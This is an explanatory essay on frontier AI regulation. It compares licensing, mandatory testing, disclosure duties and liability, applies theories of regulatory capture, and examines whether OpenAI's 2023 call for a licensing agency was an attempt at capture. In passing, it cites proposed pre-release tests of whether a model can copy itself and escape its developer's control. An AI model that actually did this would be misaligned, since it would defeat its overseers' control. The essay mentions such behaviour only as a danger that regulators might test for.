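# Licensing, mandatory testing, transparency and liability for frontier AI: which rules bind the leading labs and which protect them

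## What are the four kinds of rule, and what does it mean for a rule to entrench a firm?

Frontier AI regulation is the enacted and proposed law governing frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 the European Union, the US Congress and several American states have all drafted rules, and the labs have publicly asked for some of them. Critics distrust these requests, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which discusses the regulation of digital platforms and AI tools, argues that companies calling for rules often help to write them and so turn "public fears into private moats", meaning lasting advantages that keep competitors from taking a firm's customers. Whether this criticism is fair in a given case depends a good deal on which kind of rule the company asked for.

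Most of the debate concerns four kinds of rule. Licensing, or ex ante approval, forbids a developer to train or release a model until a public authority has approved the model or the developer. Mandatory testing requires a developer to have a model assessed for specified dangers, by its own staff or by an outsider, but the developer doesn't need anyone's approval unless the law adds that requirement. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish or report information such as safety policies, test results and incidents. Liability makes the developer pay for harm it causes. Its two main versions are negligence, under which the developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care, and strict liability, under which it pays however careful it was.

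| Instrument | When it acts | Who judges the lab | What the judge can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Before training or release | A government agency | Refuse permission |
| Mandatory testing | Usually before release | An auditor, or the lab's own testers | Put the findings on record |
| Disclosure duty | Before release, and again after incidents | The public, and the officials who receive reports | Criticise, investigate, buy elsewhere |
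| Liability | After harm | A court | Order payment |

The table simplifies the timing of liability, because a company that expects to lose a lawsuit may change its plans long before any accident.

### One release under each rule

Suppose a lab named Halden has spent $400 million training a model and wants to release it on 1 March. Halden's engineers know the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

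Under a licensing law, Halden applies with its test results and security plans, then waits for approval. If the review takes ten months, the model reaches customers the following January, when it may be well behind the newest ones. If the agency refuses, Halden has spent $400 million on a model it cannot sell. The company may also have to apply again when it updates the model, depending on how large an update the law allows under the original approval.

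Under a testing law, Halden gives an outside evaluator access to its model in January. The evaluator spends some weeks trying to make it break into practice networks, succeeds, and writes a report. Halden may still release the model on 1 March, but the report is now a dated record of the bad result.

A disclosure law would require Halden to publish its safety framework, which describes the dangers it looks for and how it plans to deal with them, and to report serious incidents to the state. California's law usually allows 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. None of this gives officials the power to hold the model back. The pressure on Halden comes from customers, journalists and legislators who read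 what it published.

If liability is the only rule, nothing happens on 1 March. In September thieves use the model to get into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. It has to prove that the model contributed to the break-in. If the standard is negligence, it also has to prove that Halden was careless. Its obvious first exhibit would be an evaluator's report from January, if a testing law had produced one. If the standard is strict liability, Halden's precautions are no defence.

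### How the categories overlap

Real bills mix these instruments. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies, the basis of negligence, with a federal power to block unsafe models. Even a bill with a single instrument can be hard to classify. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that a duty to publish a model's scores on set benchmarks works as a testing requirement, and that compulsory government review of audits before release works as a licence.

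Their own four categories are disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Registration means giving the government information about a system, so it resembles a duty to disclose mainly to officials, and it sometimes comes with a ban on unregistered systems. Auditing means that an auditor checks a system against regulations, best practices or standards, and it overlaps with much of mandatory testing. For each proposal, they considered whether the technology exists to comply with it, whether government could run it, and whether it would reduce the harm in question.

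Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) finds that all four kinds of rule face the same obstacles. Government lacks expertise (fewer than one in a hundred new AI PhDs entered American public service in 2022), experts have not agreed on standards, and it is hard to define in law which systems are covered when developers update them constantly. Licensing also gives established companies an advantage, because they can bear its costs more easily than small ones. The brief estimates that setting up the agency and standards for a licensing scheme, such as the one OpenAI's chief executive urged on the Senate in 2023, would take months if not years. It favors compulsory or voluntary reporting of harmful incidents, and outside audits under government oversight.

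Liability is not one of the four. Guha and colleagues chose the most commonly proposed interventions and said their analysis could extend to others. It applies only partly to liability. Courts already exist, so there is no new agency to staff, but a judge deciding what counts as reasonable care would face the same lack of agreed standards.

### Constraint and shield

It is useful to compare rules on two separate scales, constraint and shield. Constraint is how much a rule changes what a lab does, or costs it, compared with having no such rule. Shield is how much the rule protects the lab from present or future competitors. A rule entrenches an established firm when it improves the firm's market position on balance, after the firm's own costs. Suppose a rule costs the leading lab $30 million a year and keeps out a rival that would have taken $50 million of its yearly profit. The lab is $20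 million a year better off. If compliance cost $80 million a year instead, the lab would be $30 million a year worse off, even though the shield would be just as large.

Drug approval scores high on both scales. An American drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The ten months in Halden's case is close to the agency's median review time for a standard application in 2018. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. The approval process accounts for only part of that figure, which covers all research and development, but a firm without that much money does not enter the business alone.

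A rule can also shield a lab from competition while requiring almost nothing new of it. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report a former congressional staffer's view that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, because they avoid new spending on compliance and their competitors have to meet the same standard. If a statute required every developer, whatever its size, to employ forty safety specialists, a lab that already employed sixty would not need to hire anyone, but a company of twenty-five people would have to close or sell itself. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns of rules like this, which only large labs can afford to comply with.

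Legislators' usual remedy is a coverage threshold, the level of computing power, spending or revenue above which a rule applies. California's S.B. 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps of training) and that had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. Those developers must publish a safety framework. The law scores low on both entrenching and binding the large labs, because small rivals owe little or nothing and the large labs were already doing much of what it requires. CSIS observes that the bills that have become law are the modest ones that mirror industry practice.

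The best candidate for a rule with high constraint and a low shield is California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to report incidents within 72 hours, and in several respects it went further than the EU's AI Act. It applied only to models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train, and to modified versions of large models if the modification cost at least $10 million. Start-ups below those thresholds would have been exempt. A start-up that grew past them would have faced the same duties as the leaders, so the bill would still have shielded the leaders a little, but a company that can spend $100 million on a single training run can probably afford a compliance department.

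A threshold that exempts small competitors also leaves any risk they create outside the rule. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so. The level of the threshold also greatly affects how many models a rule covers. The EU applies its heaviest duties from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and its AI Office can designate smaller models individually. Using the research group Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Those are outsiders' estimates, and the true numbers may be higher, but on these figures the lower threshold covers about six times as many models.

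### Preemption

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, makes any American bill harder to score. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), Congress can preempt state law expressly, in a statute's text, or by implication, through the statute's structure and purpose. Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. Floor preemption, as a Duke University guide (2022) calls it, sets minimum requirements and allows stricter state rules, while ceiling preemption prohibits them.

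Several federal proposals from 2026 pair new duties with preemption of state law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The next month they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for outside assurance of models, mandatory safety frameworks and enforcement powers. The bill would still preempt state safeguards, as the advocacy group ARI notes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws.

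How much a federal bill constrains labs depends on the state rules it removes as well as the duties it adds. Illinois, for example, has approved a law, S.B. 315, that requires outside evaluation of frontier models. If a federal statute required labs to publish a safety framework but overrode the Illinois law without a similar evaluation requirement, a lab would have less to do than before Congress acted.

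### Two forms of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. In the theory's classic form, published in 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it generally "is designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. In his version, established firms support strict rules, especially licensing, because the rules keep newcomers out. Later scholars added a second version, in which the industry uses its influence to weaken rules, fill them with exceptions, or block them altogether. A lab seeking the protection Stigler described wants rules that strongly shield it from newcomers and may accept some constraint in return, while a lab seeking weak rules wants low constraint and may not care about the shield.

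Wei and colleagues' definition of capture covers both versions. It requires that a policy go against the public interest and that industry influence brought it about, so entrenchment alone does not prove capture. The FDA's approval process shields established drug companies, but it may still be good policy if it keeps enough dangerous medicines off the market. Capture also does not always entrench a firm, because a rule too weak to bind the leading lab may not bind its rivals either.

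To find out which outcomes people close to AI policy feared, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly American. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models. The channel of influence that experts named most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was what the study calls agenda-setting, in which companies steer the conversation toward some problems and away from others. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Ten interviews mentioned influence through academics, such as by funding their research, and nine mentioned the selective release of information. The published abstract adds two channels with seven mentions each, which are officials' deference to people of high standing and influence through the media. These counts measure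 how often experts thought a channel important, not how much it changed policy.

Most interviewees worried that regulation would be too weak or would never arrive. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts were skeptical of the idea. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training runs cost billions of dollars, because the cost of computing already keeps most firms out. A think-tank executive said that AI developers were not yet using regulation to protect themselves from competitors because their products were not yet commercially successful. The executive's reason is less convincing now that California and New York have adopted $500 million revenue thresholds, which presuppose developers with large sales. The economist's reason is still persuasive, though it applies much more to companies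 training a frontier model from scratch than to those building on models that others have released.

Most interviewees also did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. In early 2024 there was little to capture, because the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI.

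## How can a rule profit the firms it burdens?

A firm can profit from a costly rule if the rule hurts its competitors enough to let it charge more or take their customers. Economists worked out most of this reasoning between 1971 and 1983.

### Why an industry might prefer rules to money

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that the powerful American oil industry chose import quotas over a cash subsidy because cash would have attracted new refiners, and the established ones would have had to share it with them. The quotas raised the price of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year, though he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much.

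Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to use the state to control entry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938. In trucking, the number of federally licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew immensely. Mergers could explain some of that fall, but by the time of his writing the government was receiving more than 5,000 applications for new certificates a year.

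An industry can also use rules against a different industry. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Road damage cannot explain that difference, but a truck running between two stations competes with the train. Comparing weight limits across the states, Stigler found stricter ones where rail journeys were short and trucks threatened the railroads most. He also found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good, so the railroads did not get everything they wanted, and road quality apparently mattered too.

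### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler argued that voters put up with such rules because each of them loses too little to bother learning about them. Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), added that the rules often have sincere supporters as well. He had joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, company representatives did not always oppose the expensive rules, and some were afraid he would get the rules removed.

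Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the closures remove their legal competition for a day. Regulators are content too, because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and large developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that the alliance need not be cynical. It also gives the developers a plausible motive, since technical leadership has passed among five or six companies and the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80% since 2023. A lab in that position might well want relief from competition, but this doesn't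 show that any lab has obtained a rule for that purpose.

The theory also fits almost any safety rule, since almost any rule will have some sincere supporters and some firm that profits from it. The presence of a bootlegger is no evidence for or against the Baptists' case. Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

### When does the leader gain?

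*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows how to calculate whether a firm profits from something that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'. In its model, one dominant firm sets the price, and a fringe of small rivals accepts that price and produces until one more unit would cost more than it brings in. The dominant firm meets the remaining demand. If the fringe's costs rise, the fringe offers less at every price, so the dominant firm can charge more without losing sales.

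Write p for the price, x for the number of units the dominant firm sells and AC for its average cost per unit. Its profit is (p − AC) × x. If a rule changes the price by Δp and the firm's average cost by ΔAC while its sales stay the same, its profit changes by (Δp − ΔAC) × x. The firm therefore gains when

Δp > ΔAC

The established firm gains when the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises the firm's own average cost. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Scheffman and Higgins explain in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm that doesn't meet the condition at its old level of sales may still profit by changing how much it sells.

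How far the price rises depends on the rivals and the customers. For small changes, Salop and Scheffman's model gives

Δp = ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × η)]

Here ΔMC is the rise in the rivals' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), and σ is the leader's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of the rivals' supply, η, is the percentage by which the rivals expand output after the same rise.

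Suppose the leader has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and η is 5. A rule that adds $3 to the rivals' cost per unit raises the price by $2. If the leader sells 100 million units, it gains $150 million when the rule adds 50 cents to its own cost per unit, but loses $50 million when the rule adds $2.50. If customers were more sensitive to price, with an ε of 4, the price would rise by only $1.

Salop and Scheffman point out that this strategy is safer than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. A firm using it doesn't have to sacrifice profit now for an uncertain reward later, and can gain even if every rival stays in business. One example they give is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the leader almost nothing.

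Evidence that a firm could profit in this way does not prove that it did. Scheffman developed the theory while working on an FTC case against the major oil companies, which had allegedly planned to overbuy crude oil to squeeze independent gasoline sellers. The companies' documents contained hints of such thinking, but sales figures showed that the independents were growing and gaining market share, largely by selling fuel they had bought from the majors.

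### Fixed costs and the size of the firm

Much of the cost of complying with an AI rule is fixed. A safety framework takes about as much work to write for a model with ten thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, 2% for one with $500 million and 50% for one with $20 million.

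Good rules can also have this effect, and not only in drug approval. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman accepts much of Stigler's argument, but in a less absolute form. Peltzman points out that the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market.

Comparing a rule's cost with revenue can overstate the burden on a start-up, however. A company with $20 million in sales and $1 billion from investors can pay $10 million without much trouble, but the same bill could bankrupt a company that relies on its sales.

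A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives firms no direct reason to raise prices. It protects the leading firm by driving out a competitor or keeping one from entering. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can profit this way even when its own fixed costs rise as much as everyone else's.

For example, suppose two labs share a market, each earning $100 million a year before fixed costs of $20 million. Either would earn $250 million before fixed costs if it had the market to itself. A new rule raises fixed costs to $100 million, so neither lab makes a profit while both operate, and one closes. The other then makes $150 million, up from $80 million before the rule, even though its compliance costs are the same as those of the lab that closed. But if the rule had raised fixed costs only to $90 million, both labs would have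 stayed and each would have been $70 million worse off. A lab that backs a moderately expensive rule in the hope of losing a competitor may therefore raise its own costs and still have the competitor.

To profit from a rule, the lab that pushed for it must also be the one that survives. Hviid and Olczak argue that a firm planning to leave the market would have no reason to push costs up, so its rivals should take the push as a sign that it means to stay. A lab with large cash reserves can send that signal more convincingly than one short of money.

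If the rule instead exempts every developer with less than $500 million in revenue, the company with $20 million in sales owes nothing, and neither does any other new entrant until it is fairly large. The exemption removes the burden on small firms but creates a step at the threshold. A company with $499 million in sales pays nothing, while one with $500 million pays $10 million. If a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in sales to make up the loss, so it has some reason to stay just under the threshold unless it expects to reach about $550 million. A company whose sales double every year would grow from $500 million to $550 million in around seven weeks, so the step would hardly affect it. The step matters more to a specialised firm that is growing slowly.

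Legislators could also make duties rise gradually with risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes tying a lab's basic safeguards to recent measurements of its risk, partly because firms can game a sharp threshold more easily. It keeps sharp thresholds for urgent cases, such as a model that crosses a danger level its developer declared in advance.

### Other ways to shield a leader

A rule can also protect an established lab through delay, official discretion, standards that copy its existing practice, and relief from lawsuits or stricter state law. Licensing, mandatory testing, transparency and liability rules differ in which of these forms of protection they can provide.

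| Channel | Licensing | Mandatory testing | Disclosure duty | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before entry | Yes, during the review | Only if release must wait for the result | Only if the law sets a notice period | No |
| Official discretion | Yes, the agency can refuse | If officials choose the auditors or the pass mark | Slightly, when officials choose whom to investigate | Little, because courts decide |
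| Standards modelled on leaders' practice | Through the conditions of the licence | Through the choice of tests | Through the required contents of reports | Under negligence, but not strict liability |
| Relief from lawsuits or state law | If approval is a defence or overrides state rules | If passing earns a safe harbor or overrides state rules | If filing earns a safe harbor or overrides state rules | If the statute caps damages or replaces state claims |

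Delay hurts the applicant and helps firms that are already selling. While the imaginary lab Halden waits ten months for its licence, a competitor with an approved model keeps customers Halden might have won. But the competitor faces the same wait for its next model, and AI models go out of date quickly. Delay therefore protects an AI lab less than it protects a drug company, which can sell one approved medicine for years. Delay can also raise prices for customers. Stigler cites a finding that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state, because of the expense and delay of federal reviews.

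Discretion favors firms that officials know and depend on. R Street argues that legislators and regulators have to rely on developers to explain complex AI systems, and that the big companies have already paid the fixed cost of organizing politically. Entrepreneurs who have not yet started a company have nobody to represent them. These advantages matter more when officials have more discretion, so they matter most under licensing, which gives officials the most.

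Yandle traces the practice of writing leading producers' habits into law to the thirteenth century, when London's weavers obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match the London standard. The rule let the Londoners carry on as before but forced weavers who used other dimensions to change. Negligence law can have a similar but milder effect without a new statute, because courts often treat an industry's customs as evidence of reasonable care. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that early regulation may lock in early designs, and favors relying on general tort law, the law of compensation for harm. Tort law avoids a fixed code, but a judge who asks what careful AI developers normally do will probably look at the largest ones.

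Relief from lawsuits or state law mainly reduces the constraints on a firm, but it also protects the firm from competitors that can't get the relief on the same terms. Suppose a safe harbor requires an audit costing $10 million. A lab that expects to pay $200 million in claims will buy the audit. A start-up with $5 million in assets can't afford it and has less to gain, since no court can collect more than the company has. But the start-up may still lose sales if large customers start to insist on certified suppliers. Preemption can have a similar effect. A federal law that overrides state duties on the largest developers saves money only for them, because their small competitors never owed those duties.

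### How rules can help new competitors

A hospital that wants to buy an AI system usually can't check for itself how safe the system is, so it may pay extra for a famous name. A test result that the hospital trusts helps an unknown company compete with better-known ones. Licensing and public safety reports could do the same, provided that the entrant can afford them and customers believe them. Salop and Scheffman write that if a measure raises customers' demand as well as firms' costs, one has to weigh the two effects against each other, and customers may be better off even at a higher price.

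A rule can also fall only on the largest firms. In the Salop-Scheffman formula, such a rule raises the leader's average cost but not its rivals' marginal cost, so the price doesn't rise and the leader loses. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a rule of this type, which would place the heaviest duties on a class of "systemically important" labs. The idea comes from banking, where regulators hold the biggest banks to stricter standards because their failure would endanger the rest.

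Stigler's evidence suggests that legislators often favor small firms. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries received an allowance equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. He concluded that small firms have more influence in politics than in an unregulated market. The revenue thresholds in recent AI laws fit that pattern fairly well.

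A rule that raises everyone's costs can still increase some small competitors' profits. In Salop and Scheffman's model, these firms pay more to produce but also sell at a higher price, so their profits may rise or fall. A small lab that already meets a new standard would get the higher price at little extra cost.

### How much evidence does a finding of capture need?

Since regulation always helps somebody, a critic can always find a winner and call the rule captured. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object to this way of arguing. They blame Stigler in part, who held that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy. In their view a finding of capture has to establish three things:

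- what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for someone to prove them wrong
- that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest
- that the industry meant to cause the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Carpenter and Moss apply this standard to W. Kip Viscusi's argument about cotton dust. Viscusi, an economist, noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to workplace dust limits once they had complied, and he inferred that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits might have lasted because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public liked them.

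A rule that benefits existing firms may not be the result of their influence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and historians commonly attributed this to the quiet influence of existing stations, which had an obvious interest in keeping others off the air. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a study of the records found essentially no evidence of such influence. Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners, who wanted clear reception and affordable sets.

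If an AI lab endorsed a licensing bill, the bill passed, and the lab's market share rose, that would show that the lab wanted the law and perhaps that it benefited. An investigator would still have to say which rule would have served the public better, show that the final text departed from it, and trace some of the departure to the lab. Successive drafts of the bill and the lab's private comments on them would be much better evidence than market share.

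Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss real cases, and companies rarely write down an intention to harm the public. The standard suits a historian better than a legislator, who has to vote before most of the evidence exists. But a legislator can ask whether a draft rule would raise the leading firm's price by more than its costs without proving anyone's intent. Legislators should also look for attempts to weaken rules, not only for barriers to entry, because Carpenter and Moss think that industry pressure to weaken regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it.

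They also distinguish two degrees of capture. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the rule than with none, and strong otherwise. Imagine a testing law that prevents $900 million of harm a year and costs $300 million to run and obey. If the labs have changed it in their favor in ways that cost the public another $200 million, the law is still worth $400 million a year, and legislators should repair it. If those changes cost $700 million, the public would be better off if the law were repealed or replaced. R Street prefers private governance of AI to public rules, partly because of the danger of capture. It gives good reasons to expect labs to attempt capture, but it doesn't estimate how much of a safety law's benefit capture would destroy.

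## Was OpenAI's 2023 call for a licensing agency an attempt at capture?

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a federal agency to license the most capable AI models. This is the best-known request by a lab for strict regulation. Critics accused large AI companies of backing such proposals to lock out competitors. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that a heavy-handed system of prior approval would be "disastrous". The reversal suggests that the first request may have been insincere, though there are other possible explanations.

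### What Altman asked for

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman asked for:

- a federal agency to license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw a licence
- safety standards, with tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape its developer's control
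- audits by independent experts, who would check whether the model meets the standards

Senator Lindsey Graham suggested that a company would behave better if losing its licence could put it out of business. Altman agreed that an agency should clearly have that power.

Altman had been more cautious in his prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). He wrote that the government "should consider" licensing or registration, and registration need not require anyone's permission. In his written answers to senators' follow-up questions that June, *Questions for the Record* (2023), he supported developing "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe. The firmest version of the proposal was therefore a spoken answer to a hypothetical question, and OpenAI did not attach a draft bill to it.

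Altman was also vague about which models would need a licence. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to write into law, but that he would prefer one based on what a model can do. Pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and not for what models could do at the time. Under that standard, OpenAI could have gone on selling GPT-4, which it had released two months earlier, without a licence, and so could any company with an equally capable model.

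Altman repeatedly asked the senators to spare small companies, open-source projects (which publish their models for others to use and modify) and independent researchers. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman said it might slow American companies so much that China overtook them, and it might impose burdens that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, though smaller developers would still have to follow some rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and industry critic testifying beside him, then called the second danger by its usual name, regulatory capture.

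Another of Altman's answers was more favorable to concentration. Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to be able to build the most advanced models. Altman said he saw both danger and benefits, and gave as a benefit that officials would have fewer companies to watch. That may be true, but a leading lab would also like officials to believe it. Altman added that there must be enough companies to give consumers a choice.

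### The accusation

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, made the accusation in a statement that Senator Chuck Schumer published on his website. Ng argued that large companies, including some that would rather not compete with open-source software, had an interest in "hyping up fear" of AI. He said this fear would lead to licensing or burdensome reporting requirements that would "pull up the ladder" behind established companies. In an October 2023 interview quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), he called licensing AI a "colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. The next month, in his letter *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he urged governments not to pass rules that stifle open-source development.

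That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used social media to accuse Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture through lobbying. Meta also had an interest, because it was releasing its own models for others to download and build on, and a licensing law could have stopped those releases.

Ng and LeCun were describing capture in Stigler's sense, in which established firms seek strict rules to keep newcomers out. Altman's proposed exemptions address only part of their argument. A small open-source project would have been exempt while its models were weak, but would have needed a licence once they became good enough to compete with OpenAI's best.

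### The replies

But OpenAI would probably have reached the threshold first. If Congress had set it just above GPT-4, OpenAI's next model would have had to wait for approval while competitors caught up with GPT-4 without needing any. Such a rule would slow the leader first, though it might protect the leader later if approval became harder to get or if the standards copied the leader's own methods. Altman told the senators that OpenAI wanted to build on the safety standards it had used for GPT-4, and he offered to recommend people to run the agency. A helpful expert would do the same, so these offers are weak evidence of his motive, but they show how a leading lab could have shaped a licensing system.

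There is also some evidence that Altman's fear was real. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted him as having written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman wrote that in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI and had an AI company to protect. Marcus, who was sitting next to Altman, told the committee that Altman's sincerity was obvious in person. Ng himself granted that some people who voiced such fears were sincere. But Altman could have sincerely feared the technology and also preferred rules that suited his company, which would make him both the Baptist and the bootlegger in Yandle's account.

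Altman also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance. This weakens the case that personal greed motivated him, though an executive without shares may still want his company to beat its competitors.

IBM, the other company at the hearing, did not want the agency. Its representative, Christina Montgomery, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators, although she later accepted that Congress might need something more specialised. IBM was a big company but not among the leaders in building the largest models, so licensing could have kept it out. Its opposition is therefore only weak evidence against the view that licensing would clearly have benefited big companies.

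### What would each kind of firm do next?

A company's later behavior is better evidence of its motives than its tone at a hearing. The table compares OpenAI's actions with those expected of two hypothetical firms, one that wants protection from competitors and one that wants safety rules for their own sake.

| Decision | Firm seeking protection | Firm seeking safety | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to set the threshold | Low enough to catch smaller rivals | High enough to spare them | Asked for a high threshold, but gave no figure |
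| Strict rules for its existing models | Accepts them if rivals suffer more | Accepts them if it thinks the models are dangerous | Opposed a "high-risk" label in Europe |
| Details of the licensing law | Proposes terms that rivals can't meet | Proposes terms that small firms can meet | Left the details open in June 2023 |
| After the politics change | Keeps asking if a licence would still protect it | Keeps asking if it still sees the danger | Opposed prior approval in May 2025 |

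OpenAI does not match either firm well. Its record looks more like that of a company that supports regulation in general but resists particular rules when they are close to being adopted. Blumenthal said at the hearing that many industries tell Congress they favor rules, "but not those rules", though he thought the witnesses were different.

Supporting a law that does not yet exist also commits a company to little, and it can win the company goodwill. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. A wish to be trusted in Washington would explain much of Altman's testimony, even if he had no plan to exclude competitors.

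### OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

A month after the hearing, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that *Time* had obtained from the European Commission. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials in Brussels they were worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which would bring duties of transparency, traceability and human oversight. In September, the company followed up with a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was not itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

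In the paper, OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also asked to be able to update models quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first, and for exceptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to review.

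OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It placed a shorter list of duties on powerful "foundation models", a separate category that OpenAI said it supported. Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told *Time* that the company had used talk of public benefit to hide a financial interest in weaker rules. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another campaign group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

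This is an accusation of the other kind of capture, in which a company weakens the rules, and it is hard to reconcile with Ng's. A high-risk label would have burdened every developer of general-purpose AI, including small ones. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers therefore had some reason to support the label, but OpenAI opposed it. The documents also don't show how much OpenAI changed the law, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems too.

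OpenAI sent its paper eight months before the Senate hearing and two months before it launched ChatGPT. The company told *Time* that European policymakers had asked for its views, that the Act had changed a great deal since, and that OpenAI had spoken publicly about the technology's growing capabilities. Its managers may have become more worried after they built GPT-4. But in May 2023 Altman was still unhappy with the Act. He told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, then said it had no plans to leave.

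A company can oppose heavy duties for GPT-3 and support a licence for much stronger models without contradicting itself. But if it always wants the strict rules to start with the next generation of models, it never has to follow them. Altman's 2023 position should therefore be judged by what he said once the models had improved.

### The reversal in May 2025

Altman testified before the Senate again on 8 May 2025, at a Commerce Committee hearing on competition with China. The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by attacking European regulation. He later asked how harmful it would be if America created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

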